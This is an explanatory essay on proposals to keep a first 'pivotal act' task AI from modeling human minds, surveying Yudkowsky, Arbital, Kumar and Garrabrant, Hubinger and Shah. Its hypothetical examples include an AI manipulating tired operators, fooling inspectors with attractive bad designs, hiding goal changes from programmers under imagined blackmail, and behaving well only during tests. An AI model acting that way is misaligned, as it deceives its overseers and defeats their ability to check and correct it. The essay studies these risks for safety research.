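# Keeping a First Pivotal-Act AI from Modeling Human Minds

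## Pivotal acts, task AI and what it means to model a mind

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have proposed that the first AI strong enough to change the world's course should know a great deal about physics and engineering but very little about human minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the idea its best-known form. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, describes an AI that its designers have prevented from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of simple models allows. The name refers to B. F. Skinner and the behaviorists, psychologists who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Proponents hope that a behaviorist AI would be much worse at deceiving or manipulating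 its operators, the people who run it.

An ordinary commercial assistant would be nearly useless if it were barred from modeling human minds. The proposal makes sense only under a particular forecast of how powerful AI will arrive, and only if the first such system is given a particular kind of job.

### The reasoning behind a pivotal act

In a written conversation in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed how hard it would be to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two. Yudkowsky said that in the best case, for three months to two years after the first AGI, very few actors would have one and they could agree not to make it dangerously powerful. After that, too many groups would have the code, and one of them would increase its intelligence far enough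 to destroy the world. He said somebody therefore had to use an early system to prevent this, by doing something unaided humans could not do, since otherwise people could do it now.

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, which MIRI hosts in an edited version, Yudkowsky rejects two ways of avoiding it. The first is for everybody to refrain from building AGI. Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. An agreement among the strongest actors only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. The second is to build something weak and safe. Yudkowsky compares this to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

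Yudkowsky's estimate of the lag between leaders and followers was a guess about systems that did not yet exist. In late 2026 the best freely downloadable models trail the leading companies' models by some months, which fits the short end of his range. No one knows whether the same lag would hold once AI systems speed up their own development.

On this reasoning, a pivotal act is a single action, taken with a first powerful AI, that changes the world enough to stop others from building a catastrophic one. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that before late 2021 "pivotal" could also describe catastrophes. It also warns against stretching the term to cover achievements that are merely useful, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

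Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is building self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run large AI models. He does not propose to do this. In the conversation with Ngo, he said he had another act in mind that would be easier to carry out safely but just as politically unacceptable, and that the GPU example let him tell an outraged listener, "I don't actually plan on doing that." His 2022 list describes the example as a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need. The example thus shows roughly how capable the AI would have to be, which is capable enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology, but Yudkowsky does not state the actual plan. This makes it hard to criticize the plan or to judge how much it would require the AI to predict people.

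Ngo suggested instead having the AI make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean working in more dangerous territory. He hoped, if humanity survived at all, to get by with a superintelligence that did nothing riskier than "engineering nanosystems", which he already considered lethally dangerous. He thought solving alignment would require an AI to write AI code and "model human psychology in tremendous detail". The case for a behaviorist AI depends on this judgment that a machine that understands people is more dangerous than one that understands molecules.

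Some people who share the fear of a catastrophe reject a pivotal act as the remedy. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* agrees that humanity should make a large change of course, but objects to seeking all of it from one act by one person, institution or AI system. An institution willing to carry out such an act has bad effects just by being willing, and these could outweigh the benefit or prevent the act from happening.

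### Task AI

An AI that performs a pivotal act need not govern anything afterward. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts two designs, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's names for them. A "sovereign" pursues long-term goals in the world on its own, while a "genie", or task AI, carries out limited jobs that its operators set and that it can finish with a bounded amount of effort.

The second design, a task AI, might be easier to build safely for several reasons. It can ask its operators what they meant, before and during the work, and it needs only as much power as the task requires. Its designers also have less to specify. Telling an AI what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably less so than telling it everything that people value. Arbital describes the gain as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A drawback is that whoever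 controls a task AI will be tempted to misuse it for as long as they use it.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, illustrated the remaining difficulty with an AGI that must paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. One response is to limit what the AI can do or think about. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky explained that if a search for plans might turn up something lethal, it is better not to run the search than to run it and try to make sure it returns the right answer. A behaviorist AI applies this principle to thinking about minds. One obstacle, also noted in *Limited AGI*, is that an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

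According to Arbital, a behaviorist AI would still need solutions to most of the other problems of task AI. The page says only that it is plausible that the restriction would make those problems significantly easier, which is a weaker claim than critics sometimes assume.

### What counts as a human model

A human model is any part of an AI that predicts what people think, want, approve of or do. An AI can acquire one without anyone intending it to, and an AI that learns to write persuasive letters probably will. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant used the term chiefly for models that an AI learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behavior or approval. One of their examples is a program that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. They distinguish the approval it predicts from what people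 would want on reflection.

Human models differ greatly in depth. Kumar and Garrabrant also imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, and the same project can show the range:

| What the AI models | Example from the transit project |
|---|---|
| A body as a physical object | How hard a train can brake before standing passengers fall over |
| Average behavior | How many people travel at eight in the morning, and how many change to the bus when fares rise |
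| One person's beliefs | The chief planner thinks the river tunnel will cost half of what it really will |
| One operator's weak points | The reviewer skips the appendices on Fridays and gives way to a confident tone |

In the first row of the table, the AI can model a passenger much as it would a crate with a high center of gravity. In the second row, it needs only a statistical fit to ticket sales and doesn't have to model why anyone travels. From the third row on, it has to attribute thoughts to someone.

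A behaviorist AI may know what is in the first row and, depending on the approved class, some of what is in the second. Arbital does not say exactly where to draw the line, but it suggests a possible exception for the programmers. The AI might have a somewhat richer model of them, good enough to grasp some of their intentions but too poor for psychological manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant lean toward all or nothing, writing that it is important to model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and best not to model them at all if it is a bad one.

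A model of a brain can be a model of a body or a model of a mind, depending on what it predicts. In one of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act, operators tell a behaviorist AI to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, which gives them nearly two centuries to work on alignment for each week that passes outside. The AI has to know a good deal about neurons as tissue and circuitry. But a sufficiently exact physical simulation of a brain would also predict what its owner believes and decides, which makes it about as deep a human model as possible. The example therefore requires the AI to work out how to build the device without simulating whole human brains as test cases.

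### Data, knowledge and use

"Don't model people" could be a rule about the data an AI receives, the knowledge it ends up with, or the use it makes of that knowledge. Suppose an AI learns from the operators' shift logs that one operator makes mistakes after ten hours at work, and it submits a doubtful design in the eleventh hour. A ban on data would remove the logs. A ban on knowledge would require that the AI not know when operators make mistakes, regardless of how it could have learned this. A ban on use would let the AI know this but forbid it to time its submissions to exploit those mistakes.

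Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. Even if developers use data filtering, which removes chosen subjects from a model's training data, the AI may still infer something about people from what remains. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Yudkowsky similarly notes in the 2022 list that an AI would somehow have to stay ignorant of what lay behind its own source code and training environments.

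Arbital's first design bans knowledge beyond a certain depth. The AI would detect when it was about to model a mind and switch to an approved, simpler model. It would have to recognize every such case reliably, including when it is modeling something that humans only partly affect, which covers a great deal in an inhabited world. In the second design, the AI does not modify itself and its programmers know its algorithms. Human monitors could then rely on whitelisting, which means letting the AI think only about approved subjects, and never approve the subject of manipulating programmers. However, according to the page, the monitors would have trouble keeping up if the AI tried to open a new line of thought about humans once per second.

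### Deception, manipulation and theory of mind

The last two rows of the table require theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or intends.

Deception here means causing someone to hold a false belief, whether or not the system represents that belief. MIRI (2014) described a program that calculates that passing human safety inspections would serve its goals, and so behaves in ways that make it look safer than it is. Such a program models, at least roughly, what inspectors will conclude. A design program might also stumble on a fault in a stress simulator and exploit it to get a high score for a weak bridge. The engineers who read the score would then hold a false belief, even though the program doesn't represent the engineers at all. Both cases are deception under this definition, but a ban on human models applies much more directly to the first.

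Manipulation is steering someone's choices in ways that bypass their judgment, and it does not require false statements. The AI with the shift logs could submit an accurate report of its design's weaknesses when the operator is too tired to take it in, and still get a signature.

### How the proposal developed

Arbital's page on the behaviorist genie is undated. The site appears to have numbered its pages in order, and a comment by Yudkowsky (2015) from 31 December has a later number, so the page was probably in place by the end of 2015. Early drafts called the design "Butlerian", after the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and later "mindblind". In 2019 Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI made a more general case against human models and called for practical engineering research on doing without them. In May 2020 Evan Hubinger's overview of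 eleven proposals for safe advanced AI included STEM AI, a system that learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and that overseers check for thoughts about anything else. Garrabrant's debate on human modeling with the alignment researcher Rohin Shah was published in August 2021, a month before Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* traces the wider use of that term to the same period, when many readers picked it up from context without seeing the definition. In 2022 Yudkowsky included behaviorism in a list of principles for a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets its operators correct it and shut it down.

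No frontier developer is building such a system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train their leading models of late 2026 on vast amounts of human writing, and more than a billion people use AI, much of it in conversation. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who commented under the Arbital page, had expected something like this. He wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit" for the sake of safety. He thought this would happen only if the group or world was very well coordinated and every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed.

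## The case for an AI that does not model people

Christiano objected to how much a behaviorist AI would sacrifice, and its proponents agree that it would sacrifice a lot. Arbital calls the restriction "very severe" because it would rule out several obvious ways to make progress on building the AGI and on telling it what people value. Proponents hope the restriction will reduce several dangers at once and still leave the AI able to carry out a pivotal act. According to Arbital, there are few other candidates for a limit that makes an AI safer without making it useless.

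### Four dangers with a common source

Arbital groups together four dangers: manipulation of the programmers, harm to simulated people, pressure from imagined distant minds, and self-improvement. Each grows as the AI gets better at modeling some kind of mind, though not always a human one.

Yudkowsky gives an example of how manipulation could start. To teach an AI to find strawberries, one user holds various objects in front of its camera, and a second user presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. But "whatever makes the second user press the button" fits every training example equally well, and an AI that learned this goal might study the second user's psychology and find ways to cause a press without any strawberries. A behaviorist AI could learn the same wrong goal, since the restriction doesn't make the training examples less ambiguous, but it would be worse at understanding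 the user's psychology.

The second danger is what Nick Bostrom calls mind crime, the mistreatment of beings that exist only inside a computation. An AI that works around people has reason to look for models that best predict what people do and say, including what they say about their own consciousness. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* that the best such model might be "detailed enough to be a person in its own right," even without being an exact copy of anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant also include mind crime among their reasons for caution, because a model of a human may share whatever makes humans matter morally.

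Suppose an AI tests a thousand possible reactions from each of fifty operators before a meeting. If each test is detailed enough to be a person, the AI has created and discarded 50,000 people. A well-designed program might store a probability for each reaction and never run anything that resembles a person. But nobody knows how much a model could leave out and still be detailed enough to be a person. Asking the AI to find out is risky too, because predicting what people would conclude about consciousness after long thought may require simulating them as they think.

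The third danger, described in Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, arises when an AI considers what a superintelligence on another world would do, perhaps while trying to explain why no aliens are visible. To answer in detail, the AI might have to simulate a hostile superintelligence, which could then find a way to take control from inside the simulation. Alternatively, the AI might conclude that such a mind is probably simulating it, and start acting to suit the simulator. It could even be blackmailed without receiving any message. If it predicts that an imagined superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals and hides this from its programmers, it might comply. No known job for a task AI requires thinking about aliens, so Arbital recommends designing the first AI not to think about them at all.

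One commenter found this "really unconcerning", arguing that an AI with that much computing power would already have to be good at judging which of its own thoughts were safe to pursue. Another participant replied that a task AI is designed to hold back, so a simulated mind inside it that did not hold back could be dangerous even if much smaller. The same participant conceded that this was not a good problem to raise with people who already find the subject hard to take seriously.

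Yudkowsky returned to the distant minds in 2022, in a list of principles for a corrigible AI that appears in a work of fiction, *mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus*. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* explains that a civilization in the story has plans for a limited AI that it would build only in an emergency. The "Behaviorism" principle is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." Several of the other principles ought to stop an AI from giving in to imagined aliens, but the list treats not modeling other minds as the better protection. One reason is that an accurate model of a mind that resists correction must itself resist correction, so an AI that follows every principle could still contain a model that follows none of them.

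Self-improvement gets the least argument of the four. An AI needs a model of its own thinking to redesign it, and a ban on detailed models of minds can also cover the AI's own mind. According to Arbital, this would make self-improvement only "somewhat less accessible".

Even if the restriction worked perfectly, most of the alignment problem would remain, as Arbital concedes. An AI told to paint every car pink might choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, and it could make that mistake without knowing anything about minds.

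### Which subjects are dangerous to think about

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's 2021 transcript, Yudkowsky ranked human psychology as a more dangerous subject than nanosystems. Ngo asked why, since the work seemed to consist of solving intellectual problems rather than acting in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, and that an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it puts dangerous strategies within easy reach of a powerful mind.

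He did not explain why psychology ranks above nanotechnology on this test. A likely reason is that an AI that knows how to build molecular machines could find harmful uses for them, but its operators can still inspect its designs and refuse to build them. If the AI also understood how its operators think, it could find ways around them.

The ranking also includes safer kinds of AI. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to build an AI that only proved theorems and had its proofs checked by machine. An AI that only analyzed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be more dangerous, but perhaps less so than one that planned its own experiments. He said he would switch to theorem proving at once if someone gave him a pivotal act that needed nothing more, but he knew of no such act, nor of one that needed only the collider data. Avoiding psychology is part of a broader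 policy of using the least dangerous kind of AI that can perform the pivotal act. He expected the first workable alignment solution to be 98% not thinking about unnecessary subjects close to dangerous inventions, and 2% thinking about one dangerous subject with the request "please don't come up with a strategy inside it that kills us".

A second principle in the 2022 list, "Domaining", applies this policy inside the AI. The AI should learn only what it needs for its task and should conduct most of its searches within one subject at a time. It should not reason about its operators while working out how to build part of a molecular machine. The wording implies that the AI has some model of its operators, "hopefully behavioristic". Behaviorism limits how good that model is, and Domaining keeps it out of the engineering work. If Behaviorism failed and the AI learned that one operator makes mistakes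 after ten hours at work, Domaining might still stop it from using this knowledge to decide when to submit a doubtful design.

In the same list, the fictional experts consider and reject a very different idea, an AI that understands its operators' situation so well that it would invent safety features they had forgotten. They think this is too deep and too hard to pin down for an AI they might have to build in a hurry. The list gives reasons for its principles, but no experiments or proofs.

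### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is about how much operators can learn by inspecting an AI's work. In the mass transit example, operators run an AGI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, first with data from an invented city and then with data from stranger ones. The AGI produces designs that look sensible, with measurements and arguments to support them. The operators must then decide whether to use the AGI for the real city.

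According to Kumar and Garrabrant, whether a design's appeal is good evidence of its quality depends heavily on whether the AGI models people. If it does not, its designs look good mainly because it knows about transit, and looking good is reasonable evidence of being good. If it does, some of the appeal may come from knowing what inspectors like. Where a good design and an attractive one differ, the attractive one has the advantage, because the sandbox test measures only human approval. The operators lack what Kumar and Garrabrant describe as an independent audit, a check by a judgment that the AI could not have fitted its output to.

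If an AGI models the people who inspect its designs, their approval could become much weaker evidence that a design is good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of the AGI's designs are good, and that inspectors pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they pass 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half of the designs that pass are good. Now suppose that the AGI models the inspectors well enough to get 60% of its bad designs past them. They then pass 540 bad designs and the same 90 good ones, so only about 14% of the designs that pass are good.

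| Illustrative case | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passed design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI does not model the inspectors | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| The AGI models the inspectors | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 14% |
| The AGI models the inspectors and produces four times as many good designs | 360 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 50% |

Passing an inspection multiplies the odds that a design is good by the pass rate for good designs divided by the pass rate for bad ones. Here the odds start at 1 to 9. Passing multiplies them by 9 in the first row but only by 1.5 in the second. If bad designs passed as often as good ones, the multiplier would be 1 and the inspection would be useless.

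The third row matters because an AGI that understands passengers may also design better transit. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modeling humans could be the best way to perform well on many tasks. With these numbers, the AGI would have to raise its share of good designs from 10% to 40% just to make up for the weaker inspection. The argument leaves open the empirical question of whether a real system would improve that much or fool inspectors that often.

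A ban on human models would not solve the whole problem. When inspectors reject a design, the developers change the AGI and try again until the rejections stop, which can happen because a change merely hid a fault instead of removing it. Over many rounds, the developers can therefore drift toward a system whose designs fool the inspectors, even if the system has no information about them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization. They consider it much weaker than in-loop optimization, in which the system itself fits its designs to a model of human approval, because in-loop optimization happens far more often.

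A team that rebuilds its AGI thirty times would probably end up with a flaw that inspectors can't see only if such flaws were fairly common. But an AGI that scores a million candidate designs by predicted approval could find a flawed design that inspectors would rate highly, even if there were only one in the million. Kumar and Garrabrant did not measure either kind of selection pressure. They say the danger is greatest where a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one.

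Testing an AGI has been compared to testing a student. If the student studies the material, the score is a fair measure of what the student knows. If the student studies past tests instead, the score measures skill at passing tests, and the higher it gets, the less it reveals about the student's knowledge of the material. A human model is like the past tests because the AGI can use it to learn what will satisfy its human evaluators.

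The transit system is a somewhat awkward example because people will ride it, and Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even specifying the task without modeling humans at all would be hard. The argument works better for something like a heat-resistant alloy, which the AGI can design without any knowledge of people and the inspectors can test by putting a sample in a furnace.

### Errors in an AI that knows what people value

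Developers with a sound theory of how to build a safe AGI might still make an ordinary programming mistake. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the harm would then depend partly on what the AGI knows. In their toy example, someone gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the AGI's objective. An AGI whose objective concerns abstract puzzles would then pursue bad puzzle solutions, while one whose objective is an accurate account of what people value would pursue whatever people most want to avoid.

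Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, worked out this worry in more detail, using "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than everybody dying quickly. If V stands for everything people value, an AGI that maximizes V is only a sign change away from one that minimizes it. Extortion can also lead to such an outcome, because another powerful agent's most effective threat against an AGI devoted to V would be to bring about the worst outcome according to V. Kumar and Garrabrant likewise warn that an AGI that accurately represents human values and cares about them becomes a target for anyone who could gain by threatening those values.

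Yudkowsky considered a decoy as a fix. The designers could tell the AGI that the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string appearing on a piece of paper. An AGI with a flipped sign would then fill the universe with slips of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips, and an extortionist would threaten to print the string. He rejected this because the AGI would realize that anybody would print the string only because its own goals mentioned it, and would therefore leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

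His preferred solution was never to give an early task AI a complete representation of human values, especially of the outcomes that people consider worse than death. Teaching an AI from labeled examples might be acceptable if the labelers gave death and everything worse the same label, "bad".

This argument concerns knowledge of what people value, so it supports a narrower restriction than a ban on human models. An AI could know exactly when a tired inspector stops reading without knowing what that inspector most fears. Leaving out human values would also do little to prevent extinction. Yudkowsky thought that any AI powerful enough for a pivotal act was unavoidably close to one that would destroy the world, and that designers could only try hard to avoid the errors that lead there. Leaving out human values would at least keep the AI farther from outcomes worse than extinction.

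Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that an error could leave the AGI doing things its operators would disapprove of, such as breaking into supposedly secure systems or hiding what it is doing. A good psychological model of them would help the AGI work out which mistakes the operators might make and which loopholes they might miss. They wrote, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that models humans into one that manipulates them.

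### A line that overseers could check

By the 2021 debate with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant explained this closeness differently. Garrabrant still thought that a system that models people might slip into manipulating them, but was more concerned that someone inspecting the system's internals might not be able to tell modeling from manipulation. Garrabrant considered this the strongest reason to avoid human models and said that the 2019 essay had left it out.

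Garrabrant guessed that after perhaps twenty years of serious effort, overseers with tools for reading an AI's thoughts might be able to distinguish superhuman thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether an AI was thinking about people to help them or to manipulate them.

It is easier for overseers to recognize that an AI is thinking about people than to judge whether it is doing so honestly. Suppose an AI predicts that a reviewer will find an appendix confusing. It might add a plain summary at the front, or it might move its weakest result to the appendix. Both plans use the same knowledge of the reviewer and differ only in their purpose, so overseers who let the AI think about people honestly have to recognize its motive. If the AI must not think about people at all, they only have to recognize the subject of its thoughts, and a thought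 about how strongly two atoms bond doesn't resemble either plan.

The argument holds even if most thoughts about people are harmless. A ban would rule out many of these harmless thoughts, but it would give overseers a clearer sign that something had gone wrong.

Nobody yet has a test for whether an AI is modeling people. Garrabrant suggested that such a test might resemble a check for mutual information between the AI's internals and human behavior, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Garrabrant did not think mutual information itself was the right measure, and said the right concept might not exist yet. Another participant proposed ignoring any information that already follows from physics and general background facts.

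Thoughts about agents in general, such as abstract theories of how a rational agent decides, are also hard to classify. Garrabrant and Shah would both forbid them. An AI that knew nothing about humans in particular might still use such theories against whoever was running it. Garrabrant did not know whether an AI could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents, and said that many plans would fail if it could not.

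Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation, but was much more optimistic that overseers would cope. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability that a highly capable AI would be significantly easier to align if it did not model humans, and a small but not negligible probability that such an AI could save the world. Garrabrant also warned that an AI that had to work out how to reason without learning from people might reason in ways they could not follow. Garrabrant was unsure whether this risk was greater than the risk from modeling humans, and wanted researchers to study both approaches.

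### STEM AI

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described how developers might use machine learning to train such a system, which he called STEM AI. They would train it only on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Developers would have to use these tools to draw the same line that Garrabrant considered more feasible. Hubinger expected that a model without detailed knowledge of human behavior would be far less able to trick people.

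Hubinger judged the proposal on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that pursued the goal the training rewards, and inner alignment is whether the training produces a model that pursues that goal.

Hubinger thought STEM AI would probably fail the first standard. A model that did everything possible to solve science problems would, like a model with almost any other goal, benefit from having more computers and not being switched off. The best possible problem solver would therefore come into conflict with people. Hubinger still thought STEM AI could be safe overall if developers kept the model from ever becoming that kind of problem solver.

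The second part of the recipe is supposed to do this by keeping the model's attention on its problems, but Hubinger pointed out that a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could create another model that thinks about forbidden ones. For example, it might solve a difficult chemistry problem by designing and running a learning program, and the overseers' check of the first model would not cover the second.

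Hubinger saw two ways to close the gap and was unsure which was right. Developers could try to prevent mesa-optimization, which occurs when training produces a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. Or they could allow it but make sure every such search was myopic, meaning that it selected outputs by a fixed standard, regardless of their consequences.

Hubinger hoped that either would be easier in a model that knew nothing about people, because modeling an agent makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. Kumar and Garrabrant described a similar risk, which they called "unexpected agents". To predict someone who makes plans, a program may end up searching through many possible planners, and one of those it finds could have goals of its own. They believed that human models would increase this risk only slightly. If they are right, leaving people out would help developers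 only a little with inner alignment.

Hubinger also asked whether STEM AI would be useful enough to be worth building. Progress in areas such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring enormous benefits, but STEM AI could not help align later systems, and Hubinger worried that its inventions might make unsafe AI easier to build.

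## The case for an AI that understands people and is overseen

Hubinger's doubt about the usefulness of STEM AI had come up in 2019, in the comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. Rohin Shah did not dispute their reasoning about the dangers but disagreed with the essay's main point. Shah expected AI systems to contain human models and wanted researchers to work out how to deal with them. Shah argued that avoiding the models would greatly reduce performance, because what an AI ought to do depends so much on what people want.

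### How many bits a task needs

Shah began with the very large number of things an AI system could do. Its operators want only a few of them, and picking those out takes information. One bit answers a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. In the simplest case, where all N behaviors are equally likely at the start and the operators would accept K of them, the AI needs log₂(N/K) bits to reach an acceptable one.

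Suppose operators ask an AI to design a flood barrier for a harbor town, and 1,024 designs are possible. The AI can settle five questions from engineering alone, such as whether the seabed will carry the weight and whether the gates will rust shut. Each answer halves the list, which leaves 32 designs. The other questions are about the town, where the fishing boats leave at four in the morning and the residents would hate a wall between the church and the sea. If only one design would suit the town, the AI needs ten bits of information but has five, so its chance of picking the right design is 1 in 32.

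Some human preferences, such as "other things being equal, choose the plan that changes least," supply only a few bits of information because they rule out little. An AI can also take this preference too far. Shah worried that a limit on an AI's impact strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce an AI that never did anything. In the harbor example, the plan that changes least is to build no flood barrier. Shah was more hopeful about AI that learns from the state of the world. For example, an observer can infer something about what the residents value from the fact that they have kept one jetty in repair and let another rot. But an AI that draws such conclusions is already modeling people. On Shah's account, any AI with a good idea of what people want understands them well, and so brings back the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

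One reply in the proposal's favor is that a task AI only has to find an acceptable design, not the best one. If eight of the 32 remaining designs would satisfy the town, the AI needs two more bits instead of five, and the operators can supply those as plain constraints. The AI doesn't need to know anything about fishermen to follow "Keep the channel open from four to six." For a job such as building molecular machines, engineering might supply nearly all the bits. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that involve many people, and Shah also thought it worthwhile to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

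Shah thought developers could probably build AI without human models. The difficulty was strategic, because they would have to do without the most useful systems until someone solved the problems that human models cause.

### What a task description leaves out

The specification problem is the difficulty of describing a task so that people would want any result that fits the description. Operators can only supply the constraints they think of. If they specify a barrier's height, strength and cost, they may get one whose foundations run through a cemetery, because a person would not have needed to be told to avoid it. An AI that knows nothing about people has no reason to treat the cemetery differently from any other soft ground, but one that knows something about them could raise the problem itself.

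In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare this to writing laws without loopholes. People with something to gain work hard to satisfy the letter of a law and not its spirit, and a more capable AI can do more with a small ambiguity. The same difficulty affects researchers who hope to prove mathematically that an AI is safe. A complete proof would require a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Yoshua Bengio, the paper's lead author, called writing one "essentially impossible" where people and society are involved, in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

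Safety rules that seem unrelated to people can still depend on what matters to people. A commenter under the 2019 essay gave the example of rules against side effects. A robot that crosses a room moves an enormous number of air molecules, and a rule that counted every such change would forbid it to move. Designers therefore have to choose which changes count, and they choose those that matter to people. Shah argued more generally that methods such as limiting an AI's impact or confining it to a closed environment seem to avoid human models only because their proponents show that the methods are safe, without showing that they are useful.

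Another participant replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, and that it is wrong to count only fundamental physics as free of human concepts. This is a good answer for side effects, since a rule against breaking vases would hardly help an AI deceive anyone. It is less satisfactory for the cemetery. The operators could check the plans and object, but a large project contains thousands of such details, and an AI that does not know which ones people care about cannot point out the ones to check. The exception that Arbital considers, a somewhat richer model of the programmers' intentions, would help here, but it would let some knowledge of the operators back in.

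### Christiano's objection

In a comment under the Arbital page, Christiano objected that the restriction would make the AI far less useful without making it much easier to control. He found it hard to imagine an AI that developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He called such a failure "a super scary bug that indicates something deeply wrong", and expected it to cause trouble one way or another.

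An AI that would manipulate its operators if it understood them is already pursuing something they do not want. Keeping it ignorant of psychology leaves that goal in place, and the AI may find another way to pursue it, such as through chemistry or computer code. Christiano assumed that MIRI would agree that something was deeply wrong with such an AI.

Proponents can agree with that and still want the restriction. They expect the first powerful AI to have serious faults that nobody has found. Yudkowsky's 2022 list treats behaviorism as one safeguard among many. An AI with a bad goal might reveal it during testing if it had no model of its operators, because it would not know what to hide. If it had a good model of them, it might behave well until the tests were over. The restriction would then give developers a better chance of finding the bad goal, though it would not remove it. Christiano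 himself later took some interest in the approach, and in 2021 explored hiding information about humans from a model during training.

The two sides also disagree about what developers should do if they cannot remove such a bug. Christiano's comment implies that they should not rely on the AI at all. Yudkowsky forecasts that a competitor will destroy the world within a couple of years, which would leave developers less freedom to wait.

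### Two ways to use human judgment

In the 2021 debate, Garrabrant said that most plans for safe AI resemble one of two methods, both of which rely on people. Iterated amplification, which Christiano proposed in 2016 and 2017, begins with a person, such as an engineer who has to decide whether a bridge design is safe.

1. The engineer splits the question into smaller ones, such as how heavy the traffic will be and how the steel behaves in frost.
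2. AI assistants answer the smaller questions, and the engineer combines their answers into a verdict.
3. Developers train a new model to give such verdicts directly, without the intermediate steps.
4. The engineer gets copies of the new model as assistants and takes on harder questions.

The system can answer harder questions with each round. In every round, a person decides how to divide a question and which answers to trust, and the next model learns from those decisions.

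In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, an AI tries to achieve what a person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the AI has to learn it from what the person does. For example, a laboratory robot might think it equally likely that a chemist wants to keep an old sample or throw it out. The chemist then puts the sample back on the shelf. If the robot expects the chemist to do this 90% of the time when the sample is wanted and 10% of the time when it is not, it should now be 90% sure that the chemist wants to keep it. But if the chemist puts samples back out of habit, and does so 80% of the time even when they are unwanted, the robot should be only about 53% sure.

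The chemist does the same thing in both cases, but the robot reaches different conclusions because its model of the chemist differs. A robot with no model could conclude nothing from the chemist's behavior. The robot's uncertainty is also useful for safety, since a robot that is 53% sure has a good reason to ask before it throws anything away.

Garrabrant thought that both methods might be mistakes and that they were getting all of the field's attention.

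### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

Shah answered that neither method has to produce an AI that knows much about people. He suggested rating how much an AI models humans on a scale from 0 to 10. The rating depends mainly on the AI's task, and much less on who supplies the feedback. Developers could use iterated amplification to build a superb physics AI that knew little about humans, whereas an AI that sells insurance has to understand customers however they train it.

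Garrabrant agreed in part. Garrabrant's preferred form of amplification should work almost as well with friendly aliens in place of the humans, because it relies on the humans' skill at breaking up problems and not on their values. But the humans also oversee the work, and Garrabrant argued that overseeing draws on much more of what makes them human than answering a physics question does.

Shah accepted this and restated it in terms of process feedback. This is training that grades how an AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Grades for results can be nearly independent of people, as when a furnace test shows whether an alloy melts at 1,900 degrees. Nobody has an equally impersonal standard for good reasoning, so graders have to use their own judgment, and the AI learns about them from their grades. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a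 physics AI by ten but add only about 1% to what a sales AI already had, and admitted that the tenfold figure was made up. Shah had not appreciated this point before the conversation.

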